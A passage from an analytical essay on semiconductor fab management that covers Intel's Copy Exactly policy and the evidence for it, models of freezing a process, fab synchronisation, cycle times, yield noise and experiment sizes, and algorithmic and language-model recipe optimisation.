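Suppliers were a harder problem, because companies that make tools and materials are always improving their products. A supplier might replace a seal with a better one and not think it worth mentioning. WikiChip's *Copy Exactly! (CE!)* says that a supplier had to submit the first example of a part for Intel's approval. The design was then locked, and a yearly audit checked that nothing had changed. McDonald says that Intel still wanted suppliers' improvements, although WikiChip's description makes the lock sound permanent. Improvements had to go into the development line first, and from there to the production fabs.

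Parker took a similar approach when buying tools. He sometimes made a manufacturer keep building an old model it wanted to replace, because the process already ran well on it. He also turned down Nikon's offer to design a lithography machine specially for Intel, preferring the model that memory makers used. They were buying about half of Nikon's output, so he knew Nikon would have to make that model work.

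Many engineers disliked the policy. They had trained to improve things, and McDonald notes that schools treat copying as cheating, but Intel now judged its production engineers on how faithfully they reproduced someone else's process. Lécuyer reports that some were angry enough to resign. The restriction eased once a new fab was running steadily at high volume. Its engineers could then take a leading role in improving the process, as long as they tried each change at one site before the others adopted it.

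### From the process to the whole factory

For the 0.5-micron transfers, Intel mostly limited copying to things that might affect the process or how staff ran it. The engineers involved then recommended extending the method to speed up the opening of new factories. At 0.35 and 0.25 micron, Intel made almost every aspect of its fabs identical, under the name "Systems Synergy". Plant managers from different sites sat on a steering committee, and joint teams of engineers worked out the details of each process step and type of equipment. Other joint teams covered manufacturing operations and automation.

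Chao and Splinter list suppliers, plumbing, the clean room and even training methods among the things Intel copied. Parker says that when Intel opened its fab in Ireland, 300 of the Irish staff first worked alongside fab staff in California, then went home with exactly the same recipe and equipment. As with TSMC's Arizona recruits, some of them may have needed the training only because they were new to the industry. Lécuyer says that only the workforce differed between a new fab and the original.

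Barrett says that Intel's factories even had the same paint, tiles and air conditioning. The air conditioning is easy to justify because it affects the temperature, humidity and cleanliness of the air around the wafers. Paint could matter inside the clean room because some paints give off vapours that might spoil the resist, and paint can also shed particles. If Barrett means the clean-room floor tiles, they could affect vibration, static electricity and, if they are perforated, airflow past the tools.

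It is much harder to see how the colour of a corridor or the tiles in a cafeteria could affect a chip. Barrett doesn't give an engineering reason for copying either, and McDonald warns against spending time and money on matching things that don't affect the process. But ordering the same paint costs very little, while arguing about which walls matter could take engineers a lot of time. Allowing no exceptions, even for paint, also makes the rule easier to defend when someone wants to use a different pump.

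### What happened at 0.5 and 0.25 micron

Intel transferred the 0.5-micron process from the development line to two new factories, and McDonald reports that both had the same yields as the original line. The three lines then improved together because Intel applied each improvement to all of them. Product quality, reliability and manufacturing efficiency also matched closely. McDonald says Intel completed the transfers in record time, but he doesn't say how many months they took.

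The method helped engineers find the cause of a problem when copying failed in one of these transfers. They had found a very subtle fault in the chip's thin metal lines. Normally they would have had to consider every difference between the fabs, but here they could review a short list of approved exceptions and look for copying mistakes. That left two possible causes, and within a week a simple experiment on test wafers traced the fault to a typing error made when entering a recipe.

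With two suspects, there are only three possible explanations (either one alone, or both together), compared with 210 such explanations for 20 changes. McDonald estimates that the old method would have taken many weeks to find the error, which is plausible but impossible to check. The case also shows a weakness in Copy Exactly, since matching the physical inputs should have caught the wrong recipe setting before it damaged the metal lines.

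According to McDonald, by the 0.25-micron node new factories routinely matched the original factory's yields from the first wafer they ran to check the line, and Intel was confident enough to start volume production immediately. Chao and Splinter likewise say that the Intel U had disappeared. Gasser reports better output from the 0.5-, 0.35- and 0.25-micron transfers.

All of these accounts come from Intel. McDonald had helped run the start-up of Intel's Irish fab, so he was judging a method he had put into practice. His yield graphs are normalised for die size, and he describes them as typical without saying how many other transfers there were. Intel also never ran an experiment in which it sent one process to several similar fabs and let half of them make changes, which would settle the matter.

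McDonald's comparison also mixes existing and new fabs. The two factories that struggled at 1.0 micron already ran other processes, while the two that succeeded at 0.5 micron were new. A new fab can order identical equipment instead of having to fit the process around what is already there. The one new factory in the 1.0-micron example also matched the development line at first, under the old method. The 0.8-micron case is better evidence for Copy Exactly, because that factory was new and still needed about a year to reach equal yields. But it is a single factory, and one bad reliability problem may account for much of the delay.

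The results are still fairly convincing because the 0.5-micron lines continued to match one another. At 1.0 micron, even the new factory diverged from the development line after about two years. Requiring all sites to make the same changes at the same time should prevent such divergence.

### What else changed at Intel

Lécuyer's history suggests that Intel's recovery had important causes besides Copy Exactly. He reports that the company's yields rose from about 50% in 1985 to more than 80% in 1992, and that its equipment was in use 20% of the time in 1984 and 60% by the early 1990s. Over the same years, Barrett closed the least productive factories, trained engineers and technicians in statistical process control, bought more reliable tools and had suppliers maintain them. Intel also rebuilt its clean rooms and spent hundreds of millions of dollars on automation.

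The formal rules that McDonald describes date from about 1992, too late to explain most of this improvement. The looser copying of the late 1980s may explain part of it. The new development fabs probably also helped, because a process that already has high yields and little variation is easier to copy than one that barely works.

Lécuyer credits Copy Exactly with enabling new fabs to match the development fab's yields almost immediately, which had previously taken two years. He is an academic historian with no obvious stake in the answer, but for these passages he relies largely on McDonald's article and interviews with people from Intel, so his agreement with them is not independent confirmation.

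Lécuyer says that no other company in Japan or the United States standardised its factories as Intel did. In Japanese companies, each plant had its own manufacturing processes. Yet average yields in Japan were about 75% in 1986, compared with 60% in the United States, and Intel engineers who visited Japanese plants from 1983 onwards found yields of around 90%. Japanese companies also increased production quickly by rapidly raising each plant's yield.

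The Japanese plants had high yields without being copies of one another, so Copy Exactly can't have been the only way to run several good fabs. Chip processes were simpler in the mid-1980s, though, and the Japanese approach might not have worked as well at 0.25 micron. Copy Exactly suited a company that had learned to make a process work in one fab but kept losing that knowledge when it opened another.

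## When freezing a process pays, and what it costs

Under Copy Exactly, engineers must hold back changes that would probably improve the process. Intel's managers thought this was worthwhile, but a company with a simpler process or a longer-lived product might do better by making changes as soon as it can. Terwiesch and Xu (2004) modeled this choice mathematically in *The Copy-Exactly Ramp-Up Strategy*.

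### Learning a recipe and changing it

The model separates learning from process change. Engineers learn when they get closer to what the current recipe can achieve, for example by finding out why one chamber drifts. They change the process when they replace part of the recipe or equipment with something better, such as a faster furnace. Terwiesch and Xu compare this to learning the piano, where a pianist can keep practising a piece she knows or start a harder one, which she will play worse at first.

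A faster furnace can have the same effect in a fab, because it may need different temperatures. Engineers still remember how to run the old furnace, but some of that knowledge is no longer useful.

In symbols, let K be the engineers' knowledge of how to run the current recipe, and R the recipe's potential. L is the effort the company puts into learning, and C is the rate at which it changes the recipe. Then

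dK/dt = aL − bC

dR/dt = C

Each unit of learning effort (*L*) adds *a* units of knowledge (*K*), and each unit of change (*C*) makes *b* units obsolete. Yield rises with *K*, but more slowly as it approaches 100%. The cost of processing a die falls as *R* rises, also with diminishing returns. Learning and change both cost money. At every moment, the company chooses *L*, *C* and its production rate to maximize profit over the product's life.

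Changing the process therefore makes each die cheaper to process but reduces the share of dies that work. In most earlier models, only the expense of making changes stopped a company from improving its process as fast as possible. In this model, even a free change can reduce profit, because yield falls until engineers learn to run the new version.

Under the best policy, the company leaves the recipe alone and puts its effort into learning while K is below a threshold. In one of Terwiesch and Xu's numerical examples, the fab starts with little knowledge, and the best plan allows no changes for the first two units of time. Changes then begin, and they gradually stop near the end of the product's life, when too little time is left to benefit from them.

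### A free improvement that loses money

An example with invented numbers shows why waiting can be profitable. A fab starts 1 million dies in each of two periods and sells every good one for $100, so a percentage point of yield is worth $1 million per period. Each unit of knowledge (K) halves the share of dies that fail, so the yield is 50% at K = 1, 75% at K = 2, 87.5% at K = 3 and 93.75% at K = 4. The fab begins with K = 2 and gains two more units by the start of the second period.

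An engineer proposes a change that costs nothing to install and saves $10 on every die started, or $10 million per period. It also makes one unit of knowledge obsolete.

| Decision | Yield, period 1 | Yield, period 2 | Sales | Savings | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never change | 75% | 93.75% | $168.75m | $0 | $168.75m |
| Change at the start of period 1 | 50% | 87.5% | $137.5m | $20m | $157.5m |
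| Change at the start of period 2 | 75% | 87.5% | $162.5m | $10m | $172.5m |

Making the change at once loses $11.25 million compared with never making it, while making it later earns $3.75 million. The $10 million saving outweighs the lost yield only in the later case, because losing a unit of knowledge lowers yield by 25 percentage points when yield is 75%, but by only about 6 points when it is 94%.

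A big enough improvement is worth making immediately. In this example, the saving would have to exceed $25 per die. Intel's rule had a similar exception for changes with an overwhelming competitive benefit.

### Conditions that favour a freeze

Terwiesch and Xu conclude that a freeze is most useful under five conditions:

- **Low starting knowledge.** Yield is still low, so losing a little knowledge costs a lot of chips.
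- **Difficult learning (small a).** The fab takes longer to recover what a change destroys.
- **High sensitivity to change (large b).** Even a small modification makes a lot of knowledge obsolete.
- **A short product life.** There is less time for a change to earn back the chips it costs.
- **Steep growth in demand, to a high peak.** Low yield means more lost sales.

The conclusions about starting knowledge and sensitivity are firmer than the others because they follow from the model's general assumptions. The conclusion about difficult learning comes from numerical examples, and the algebra shows that it need not always hold. Easier learning helps a fab recover from a change, but the gains may still not make up for the disruption before the product is obsolete. The conclusion about demand also comes from examples, in which faster growth brings more of the sales forward. If early volumes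 were tiny instead, an early disruption would ruin few chips.

A new leading-edge process meets most of these conditions, while one that has made the same car chips for ten years meets few, so its owner has less reason to freeze it. The model suggests that shorter product lives and finer features would make a freeze more useful, although some suppliers and industry observers argued when Terwiesch and Xu were writing that these trends had made Copy Exactly outdated.

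They also consider a pilot plant, where only the state of the process on launch day counts, and find that the company should usually learn and make changes at a steady rate throughout, with no freeze. That fits Intel's practice of experimenting in a development fab and freezing the process when it moves to a volume fab.

Terwiesch and Xu did not test their model against data from fabs, so it can't show that Intel's policy worked. They assume that change destroys knowledge, and the case for delaying a free improvement depends entirely on how much it destroys, which is represented by b. If b were zero, there would be no reason to delay. The Intel Foundation, the company's charitable arm, supported the research in part. This doesn't affect the algebra, but it is a reason to want independent measurements of b.

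Learning and process change are also harder to separate in a fab than in the model, where a change to the recipe reduces costs but never directly raises yield. Many of the adjustments that Bohn credits with raising yields would count as process change, so a complete freeze would block some of the work that raises yields. Terwiesch and Xu call for research that better separates learning from change.

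Finally, the model has only one factory, so it can justify a temporary freeze after a transfer but not a rule that keeps several fabs identical for years. McDonald gives other reasons for such a rule. Intel could move a product between matched sites with little more than a check of the masks, which let it use spare capacity at one fab to relieve a bottleneck at another. Customers who understood the method often stopped demanding new tests when production moved. An improvement found at one fab also worked at the others, so in effect more engineers were working on each step.

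### What copying costs

A volume fab that copies its equipment has to buy the models that the development fab chose earlier. Terwiesch and Xu quote B. Wood, a marketing director at an equipment maker, who complained that Intel used "some of the oldest equipment in the business". Wood had new machines to sell, but buying older models can indeed cost more. If a newer model handles 20% more wafers per hour, 50 of them can do the work of 60 old ones. If both models cost $5 million each, a fab that buys the old one spends an extra $50 million, and more if the new one is cheaper to run.

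Copying also limits what people in the volume fabs can improve. Barrett says in his Stanford eCorner talk that the policy "drives a lot of our people nuts", because they think they should be free to optimise their own plant. In *McChips*, a hostile blog post, Waddell accuses Intel of turning factory workers into zombies. He quotes the analyst Richard Doherty, who says there is "no scientific evidence" that the technique gives Intel an edge. Doherty is right that nobody has run a controlled comparison, but Waddell offers no figures showing that the policy did harm.

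Waddell also overstates how completely Intel excluded its factory staff, since engineers in the volume fabs could still propose improvements. The development engineers gave up some freedom too, because they now needed the production engineers' support to change anything. A simple improvement that one plant could have made in a week might have to wait for several sites to agree.

Some evidence on these coordination costs comes from outside the chip industry. In *Application of the Copy Exact Methodology to Systems Implementation*, Gray (2001) studied the computer maker Dell, which used the method to install the same supply-chain software in 12 factories. He found that it made installation cheaper, faster and more reliable. But coordination was expensive, some factories needed their own versions of certain features, and the project team had to support sites around the world. A fab is harder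 to copy than software, so the savings and the difficulties could both be larger.

Copying spreads mistakes as well. McDonald notes that known weaknesses in Intel's 0.5-micron process appeared at both sites. Gabriel Szulanski, a professor of strategy, says in INSEAD Knowledge's *Knowledge transfer* that Intel once copied a door that led to another building in the original factory but led nowhere in the new one. The door did no harm, but a badly chosen material could damage chips in every fab. Comparing the fabs wouldn't expose the problem, because they would all have it. Intel could reduce the risk by trying a change at one site first, but a fault that takes a year to appear might have spread to the others by then.

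McDonald himself warns against using Copy Exactly during development, which needs more creativity than such rigid rules allow. He adds that high-volume production also needs a lot of change, and that fabs running the same process should stay matched but needn't be identical at every moment.

### Matching the results instead of the tools

Terwiesch and Xu report that nearly everyone in the industry knew about Copy Exactly, but most of Intel's competitors preferred to change their processes much more aggressively during the ramp. Companies that wanted interchangeable fabs could also try to make the chips match while allowing some differences in the equipment.

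IBM, Samsung and the foundry GlobalFoundries, partners in the Common Platform alliance, used this approach and called it fab synchronisation. The press release *IBM, Samsung and GLOBALFOUNDRIES Set for Fab Synchronization to Produce Advanced Chips* (Design & Reuse, 2010) describes their plan for a 28 nm process, which the European chipmaker STMicroelectronics also joined. Each company made the same test circuits in its own fab. Engineers then compared details such as transistor performance and adjusted the processes and tools so that the results would match. The companies wanted customers to be able to have a chip made on three continents without redesigning it.

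SemiAccurate's *Global Foundries on the importance of compatibility* (2011) reports that the partners promised electrical equivalence and agreed to share data on yield and reliability. But a customer couldn't move a set of masks from one fab to another. A likely reason is that engineers correct each mask for a particular fab's machines and chemistry.

Splitting production of one chip between foundries was expensive because it required a second set of masks, which cost millions of dollars. A $3 million set, for example, would add $300 per wafer over 10,000 wafers, but only $30 over 100,000. According to SemiAccurate, almost no customers were splitting a product this way. By 2013 the alliance's members admitted that their manufacturing methods were diverging because customers wanted customised processes more than the ability to move between fabs.

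SemiWiki, an industry website, doubts that Common Platform ever delivered portable designs. It says chip designers could use several foundries for the same design only because UMC, Chartered and SMIC had made their processes compatible with TSMC's. Artisan Components adapted the circuit blocks it had developed for TSMC to the other fabs. If SemiWiki is right, designs became portable because smaller foundries followed the market leader, not because equal partners synchronised their fabs.

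Samsung and GlobalFoundries tried a closer form of matching in 2014, when GlobalFoundries licensed Samsung's 14 nm process. *Samsung and GLOBALFOUNDRIES announce 14nm collaboration* calls the method "copy-smart" and says it covers materials, recipes, tools and how the steps fit together. The companies also planned to run test chips regularly to check that the fabs still matched.

These methods suit companies that already have fabs with different equipment and can't afford to replace it. They also let each partner adopt better tools sooner. But engineers have to decide which differences are harmless, and Intel adopted Copy Exactly because its engineers had often got this wrong. Two fabs can make identical test chips and then diverge as their machines age, like the two pumps in McDonald's example. Regular test chips would reveal the divergence, but engineers would have more possible causes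 to check than with copied equipment.

### Copying in other businesses

Management researchers have studied the same question in companies that open many similar outlets. Sidney Winter and Gabriel Szulanski's *Replication as Strategy* (2001) argues that these companies do much more than repeat a simple formula. They first explore until they have a business model that works, then stabilise it and copy it on a large scale, much as Intel did with its development and volume fabs.

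Winter and Szulanski distinguish between a template (a working example, such as an existing shop) and the "Arrow core". Foss (2009), in *Tracking a Moving Arrow Core*, describes the Arrow core as the full and correct specification of the features worth copying and of the places where they will work. In practice, no company has such a specification. A company that copies the whole template gets the features that matter without having to identify them, along with some useless ones such as Intel's door. Szulanski and Winter (2002), in *Getting It Right the Second Time*, therefore advise managers to copy a practice exactly and modify it only after it is running.

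In the best-known test, Jensen and Szulanski (2007, *Template Use and the Effectiveness of Knowledge Transfer*) followed Rank Xerox, now Xerox Europe, for eight years as it made three attempts to spread practices across 15 countries. Szulanski told INSEAD Knowledge that the first and third attempts succeeded and the second failed. He blames the failure mainly on the lack of a working example, since all three attempts had equal support from top management and complexity didn't explain the difference.

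The return to success on the third attempt makes it less likely that the second failed because of a steady decline at the company. However, the company did not assign templates at random, and something else may have gone wrong during the second attempt. The study also tests whether a working example helps, which is a different question from how closely people should copy it. Three attempts at an office-equipment company are weak evidence on whether a fab should match details as small as the length of a cooling hose.

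In his dissertation, *Essays on the Replication of Organizational Routines* (2006), Robert Jensen finds that moderate adaptation goes with better performance in companies that replicate outlets, but that any adaptation early or late in an outlet's life does harm. Terwiesch and Xu's model gives a similar pattern for a fab that starts with little knowledge, with few changes at the beginning and end and more in between. The agreement between such different methods is encouraging, although outlets that were already in trouble may have been more likely to make late changes.

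Having a working original to compare against also makes faults easier to find. Szulanski describes a German chemical company that copied its processes exactly in a new plant in Thailand and still had problems. Because little else differed between the plants, its engineers quickly traced the problems to the local water.

Some settings may be too different for copying to work. In *Redesigning routines for replication*, Gupta, Hoopes and Knott discuss the view that a company entering a completely new context should redesign its routines first. The redesign they studied failed, so it gives little support for that approach. A second fab for the same process is a much more familiar setting, and its owner can make it more like the first by controlling the air, water and vibration.

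### Intel's 10 nm delays

Intel's 10 nm process reached volume production several years late, which raises the question of whether Copy Exactly had stopped working. According to DIGITIMES, the delays led Intel to set a goal of completing five nodes in four years.

The delays look mostly like a failure of development, the stage at which McDonald said Intel should not use Copy Exactly. If copying had been the main problem, Intel should have had good yields in its development fab and poor ones in its volume fabs. Even a perfect copy of a process with poor yields will have poor yields. The usual technical explanation is that the process was too ambitious. Intel tried to shrink the features a great deal before EUV lithography was ready for production, so it had to expose some layers several times.

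Copy Exactly could still have contributed indirectly to Intel's 10 nm problems. SemiAnalysis' *Intel on the Brink of Death* blames them mainly on "cultural rot". A company that rewards engineers for faithful copying might discourage them from challenging a bad plan, but this is speculation. Many Intel engineers also disliked Copy Exactly in the 1990s, when the company's manufacturing was doing well.

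Intel's reliance on a single process made the failure more expensive, because its leading-edge fabs were all waiting for the same technology and none had a different 10 nm process to use instead. A second process would have reduced this risk, but it would have been expensive to develop. In 2011 GlobalFoundries put the cost of developing a process at $1 billion to $2 billion, according to SemiAccurate. TSMC also develops its processes centrally, so the risk is not specific to Copy Exactly.

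How strictly Intel copies today is less clear. In 2025 Naga Chandrasekaran, who leads its foundry technology and manufacturing, told DIGITIMES that customer feedback would be central to developing new processes. Intel plans to use a new type of EUV machine for 14A, a coming node, but Calcalist, an Israeli business newspaper, reports him saying that customers could still have their chips made with older, more mature tools without changing their designs. That would require two sets of tools to give equivalent results, as in fab synchronisation, but Intel could still copy each set exactly from one fab to another.

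## How fast a factory can learn, and what algorithms add

Engineers at a new fab have to work out whatever the documents and tools don't supply. They do this in learning cycles, and the slowest part of a cycle is usually running the wafers, so the speed of the production line largely determines how fast a fab can learn.

### Three or four full cycles a year

The usual measure of a fab's speed is days per mask layer. Robert Leachman, a professor of industrial engineering at Berkeley, says in Semiconductor Engineering's *Battling Fab Cycle Times* that fabs average 1 to 1.5 days per layer and that the best take 0.8. At the average pace, a process with 80 layers takes 80 to 120 days, which allows about three to four and a half full cycles a year. At 0.8 days per layer, it takes 64 days, which allows between five and six.

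Leachman gave these figures before 7 nm chips were in production, but they still seem about right. *Rapidus bets on ultra-fast cycle time at 2nm* (van Gerven, 2025) gives 120 days as the typical time for a 2 nm process, or 1.2 days per layer for a chip with 100 layers. That number comes from a presentation by Rapidus, a new Japanese foundry that hopes to win customers by being faster and so has a reason to overstate the typical time.

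A full learning cycle takes somewhat longer than processing the wafers, because engineers also have to test the chips and interpret the results. If the change involves a new mask, a mask maker has to produce it first. In a survey cited by Semiconductor Engineering, mask makers expected this to take about nine and a half days for 10 and 7 nm chips.

Wafers spend most of their time in a fab waiting. They travel in groups called lots, usually of 25 wafers. In the simplest model of a queue, a lot waits four times as long as its processing takes if the machine is busy 80% of the time, and 19 times as long if the machine is busy 95% of the time. Real fabs schedule their work better than this model assumes, but they face a similar trade-off. They can move wafers faster by leaving expensive machines idle more often.

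Processing wafers in lots also causes waiting. Leachman points out that a lithography machine may need only one minute per wafer, but it can still take 45 minutes from the start of a lot until a robot can carry it away. Each wafer has to wait for the other 24 in its lot, and this happens at hundreds of steps.

Cycle times are also longest when a process is new and get shorter as it matures, so engineers wait longest for results when they have the most questions.

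### Ways around the wait

Engineers can learn about one part of the process with a short-loop experiment, in which they run test wafers through only the steps they want to study and a few others needed to measure the result. For a problem involving three metal layers, a short loop might take 3 to 4.5 days at the usual speed, which would allow more than 80 rounds a year. Intel's engineers used test wafers this way to trace their typing error within a week.

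But a short loop can't reveal a problem that depends on the steps it leaves out. If heat from a later step cracks a film, the crack won't appear on a test wafer that skipped that step. Engineers also have to know roughly where the problem is before they can choose which steps to run.

A fab can also move an experiment's wafers to the front of every queue. Rapidus promises 50 days for ordinary lots and 15 days for urgent ones. At 15 days, a fab could complete about 24 full cycles a year. But every lot that jumps a queue makes the others wait longer, so a fab can do this for only a small share of its wafers.

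The third option is to run many experiments at once. If a fab starts an experiment every week and each takes 100 days, it will start 52 a year and have about 14 in progress at any time. This works well for separate questions, such as whether to change the rinse in one step and the gas flow in another. It helps much less when each experiment depends on the result of the one before, because the fab can still finish only three or four of those a year.

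Rapidus is trying to shorten the cycle itself. Fabs usually process wafers in large batches for some steps, such as cleaning or heating, but Rapidus plans to process them one at a time in every step. Slides by Ishimaru, who works for the company, show simulated reductions in cycle time of 40% and 60% from this approach, the larger one with smaller lots. Rapidus promises to cut cycle time from 120 days to 50, a reduction of 58%. But the simulations come from a paper published in 2000, long before 2 nm processes existed.

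Processing wafers singly should also give engineers more to learn from. A furnace that heats 100 wafers together tests only one temperature, whereas a machine that heats them one by one can test a slightly different temperature on each. *Rapidus’ IIM-1 Fab Construction is Completed*, by an industry analyst at Futurum Group, says foundries now need about a year to reach commercial yields on a new chip at advanced nodes, and that Rapidus is aiming for three to six months. It adds that Rapidus does not yet have data to support these targets.

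Tom's Hardware's *Japanese chipmaker Rapidus begins test production of 2nm circuits* is more doubtful, because single-wafer machines are expensive and some have lower throughput, which could lengthen cycle times instead of shortening them. Converge Digest reports that Rapidus had working 2 nm transistors on July 10, 2025, 12 days after starting its first lot. That is impressive, but the test probably needed only the transistors and a little wiring rather than a finished chip, which would make it a kind of short loop. The result also provides almost no information about yield.

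### How noise hides an improvement

Once the wafers are finished, engineers have to decide whether their change helped. This is hard because yields vary a lot even when nobody changes anything.

*Noise and Learning in Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Bohn, 1995) provides the most detailed public evidence. It draws on the yield of every wafer in a sample of batches from five plants. Four of the plants belonged to one US company and the fifth to a foreign subcontractor. In one plant, ten batches of the same product finished in the same week after supposedly identical processing, but they differed in average yield and in how much yield varied within each batch.

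Bohn estimated how often such noise would mislead an engineer. The standard experiment at these plants was to split a batch of about 25 wafers in two just before the step being studied, treat each half differently, and rejoin them for the rest of the process. Bohn simulated this by drawing two groups of 12 wafers at random from the same real batch. Since both groups had received the same treatment, any difference between them was noise. He repeated this 1,200 times for each plant and period, then calculated how often noise of that size would hide a real improvement from an engineer who simply chose the half with the higher yield.

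| | Least noisy case (plant A, 3.5 years into production) | Noisiest case (plant B) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of missing a 1% gain | 37.5% | 47% |
| Chance of missing a 3% gain | 18.5% | 40.5% |
| Chance of missing a 10% gain | 2.5% | 22.5% |
| Batches needed for a 90% chance of detecting a 1% gain | 41 | 630 |

An engineer who tossed a coin would miss 50% of the improvements, so in plant B an experiment to detect a 3% gain was only slightly better than a coin toss. These gains are relative, so a 3% gain takes yield from 50% to 51.5%. Factory managers told Bohn that most improvements after a product's first year were between 0.5% and 3%. Gains of 10%, which most plants could detect fairly well, were rare.

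Missing these small gains was expensive. Bohn estimates that one extra percentage point of yield on a single product was worth $250,000 to $2.5 million a year. But to detect a 1% gain reliably, Plant A would have needed 148 batches when it was 1.5 years into production, or about seven weeks of output at 20 batches a week.

Bohn's data are more than 30 years old. Modern fabs are far more automated, so they may well be less noisy, but they also have many more steps in which something can vary. His figures probably understate the noise in real experiments at the time, because he used ordinary production wafers. Experimental batches need special handling, and one of his informants estimated that workers processed up to a third of them incorrectly.

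Noise also depends on how people run the plant. The foreign subcontractor made the same product as plant A with the same process and was still preparing for full production, yet it needed only 50 batches to detect a 1% gain. Bohn suggests that a new plant should sometimes prioritize reducing noise over raising yield, because less noise makes every later experiment more informative.

### How many lots an experiment needs

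A standard formula shows why small gains need such large experiments. If yield varies between lots with a standard deviation of σ, and engineers want to detect a gain of δ, the number of lots they need for each of the two treatments is about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / δ²

Here 1.96 corresponds to a 5% chance of a false alarm when the change does nothing, and 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real gain. With a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, engineers need about 392 lots per treatment to detect a 1-point gain but only about 44 to detect a 3-point gain, because the number of lots needed is inversely proportional to the square of the gain.

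Detecting the smaller gain would take 784 lots in total, or 39 weeks of production at 20 lots a week. No fab would devote that much production to one question, so engineers split lots instead. The two halves of a lot go through the other steps together, so bad luck at those steps affects both halves roughly equally.

If individual wafers within a lot also vary by 5 points, comparing two groups of 12 from the same lot gives an error of about 2 points. Engineers then need about 33 split lots to detect the 1-point gain and 4 to detect the 3-point gain. Splitting lots therefore cuts the size of the experiment by a factor of more than 20, but detecting the 1-point gain still takes many wafers.

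Some changes, such as altering the whole building's air supply or cleaning machines on a new schedule, can't be tested this way because they affect every wafer in the lot.

Instead of yield, engineers can also measure something that probably affects it, such as a film's thickness, as Intel did when it matched its fabs. Bohn recommends this along with short loops, but he points out that both require engineers to know more about the process to begin with. In a new fab, they often don't yet know which film to measure.

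### Wafers to sell and wafers to learn from

Experiments use machines that could be making chips to sell. In *Learning and Process Improvement during Production Ramp-Up*, Terwiesch and Bohn model how a company should divide its capacity between experiments and production. Chips often sell for a high price during a ramp, so every hour spent on an experiment is costly. But an improvement found early benefits all the chips made later.

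If experiments take 10% of a fab's capacity for 10 weeks, the company loses one week's output. An improvement that raises output by 2% makes up this loss in 50 weeks, or in 100 weeks if the price of the chips has halved by then. Early in a ramp, when there are larger problems to find, a gain of 10% would make it up in 10 to 20 weeks. The loss is also usually a bit smaller than one week's output, since some chips on experimental wafers will work and the company may be able to sell them.

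Terwiesch and Bohn also consider managers who misunderstand where learning comes from. Economists have often treated learning as a by-product of volume, with costs falling as a factory makes more. A manager who believed this would run as many wafers as possible and see experiments as a distraction.

*Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Hatch and Mowery, 1998) disputes the volume explanation. It finds that the learning curve in chipmaking comes from deliberate work to raise yields and reduce costs. Parker estimated that each Intel factory needed 100,000 wafers to reach good yields. If Hatch and Mowery are right, that number depended on how much engineers learned from each wafer, and a fab that ran better experiments could have needed far fewer.

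Higher volume still helps, because it provides more wafers to experiment on and reveals rare faults. If a fault affects one wafer in 10,000, a fab that has made only 1,000 wafers has probably not encountered it. Engineers learn much less from extra wafers if they don't study them.

Hatch and Mowery also find that some of what engineers learn while developing a process is specific to the place where they develop it, so a transfer loses part of that knowledge. The receiving fab has to relearn it while also trying to ship chips. If its engineers also look after older processes, the new one leaves them less time to improve those.

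### Engineers against algorithms

If engineers learn mainly through deliberate experiments, an algorithm that chose better experiments could shorten a ramp. The best-known test of this is *Human–machine collaboration for improving semiconductor process development* (Kanarik, Osowiecki and colleagues, 2023). Researchers at Lam Research, an American maker of etching and deposition tools, set up a game in which engineers and algorithms competed to develop a recipe as cheaply as possible.

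Players used a simulator to etch a deep, narrow hole in silicon dioxide. They could adjust 11 settings, including pressure, power and gas flows, and had to meet targets for several measurements of the hole, such as its width at different depths. Each recipe cost an imaginary $1,000, and each batch of recipes cost another $1,000 for running the tool. A recipe chosen at random had a 0.003% chance of meeting every target.

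Six engineers with PhDs played, three senior ones with more than seven years of experience and three junior ones with less than one. The best, a senior engineer, reached the target for $105,000. Senior engineers spent roughly half as much as junior ones for the same progress. Everyone improved quickly at first but struggled near the end, when fixing one measurement often spoiled another.

The algorithms used Bayesian optimisation, which estimates statistically how the settings affect the result, then picks a next recipe that looks promising or would reduce the uncertainty. Kanarik and colleagues ran three such algorithms 100 times each, starting from 32 random recipes. Only 13 of the 300 runs beat the best engineer. The researchers let one of the other runs continue past the cutoff, and it reached the target at a cost of $739,000.

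The median cost fell to $52,000 when the best engineer started the search and the best algorithm took over at the best moment. The engineer gave the algorithm data from the early experiments and a narrower range for each setting. An earlier handover left the algorithm with too little guidance, while a later one meant paying for more of the engineer's slow progress near the end.

The engineer had an advantage at the start, knowing enough about plasma etching to ignore most of the possible recipes. Within the narrower range, a random recipe was about 90 times more likely to succeed than in the full range. Near the target, the algorithm had the advantage. The algorithms changed many settings together. The engineers changed only one or two at a time in 95% of their recipes, which makes the results easy to interpret but makes it hard to satisfy several targets at once.

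This is a good experiment, but the comparison isn't entirely even. The $105,000 benchmark is a hard target for the algorithms because it comes from one run by the best of six people, and that person may have been lucky. The algorithms also started with no knowledge of etching and couldn't see the pictures of the holes that the engineers used. On the other hand, Kanarik and colleagues found the best handover point by trying several, while a company developing a real process would have to guess it in advance.

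The simulator is another limitation. In a later talk, *Human-Machine Collaboration in Semiconductor Process Development*, Gottscho, one of the researchers, concedes that it is "not precisely predictive" of a real etch. It also covers only one step and leaves out most of the noise, drift and differences between machines that make real fabs difficult.

Halving the cost may have cut the time by much less, because the algorithms tried fewer recipes per batch. The engineers tried four per batch on average, so $105,000 paid for about 21 batches. The algorithms tried one recipe at a time, at $2,000 each, so $52,000 could pay for up to 26 batches. The true number was lower because the engineer's early batches were larger.

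Kanarik and colleagues suggest that algorithms might do especially well when a process only needs retuning, as when a company moves it to another tool. Retuning by algorithm could be very useful to a new fab, but it conflicts with McDonald's rule against adjusting settings to make a measurement pass, because an algorithm could meet its targets by compensating for a hidden fault.

### More recent tests

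Those algorithms are now dated, most obviously because they started with no knowledge of the subject. A language model has been trained on text about plasma etching and can use a manual. *VPEvolve* (2026) gave a language model process manuals, tools for examining a chip's layout, and access to the commercial software that corrects masks. The model edits the correction recipe, checks the result and uses it to choose the next edit, with up to ten evaluations per case. Mask correction suits this approach because each trial runs in software and uses no wafers.

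In the same project, the lesson from a successful edit can become misleading once other parts of the recipe change, a problem that human engineers also face. In Terwiesch and Xu's freeze model, knowledge becomes obsolete for the same reason.

Tests on real wafers are more informative. In *Automated Discovery of Laser Dicing Processes with Bayesian Optimization for Semiconductor Manufacturing*, Leeftink, Doll and colleagues (2025) used an algorithm to develop a recipe for laser dicing, which cuts a finished wafer into separate dies. The laser made three passes with 11 adjustable settings. The recipe had to be fast and leave the dies strong and free of serious cracks and chips.

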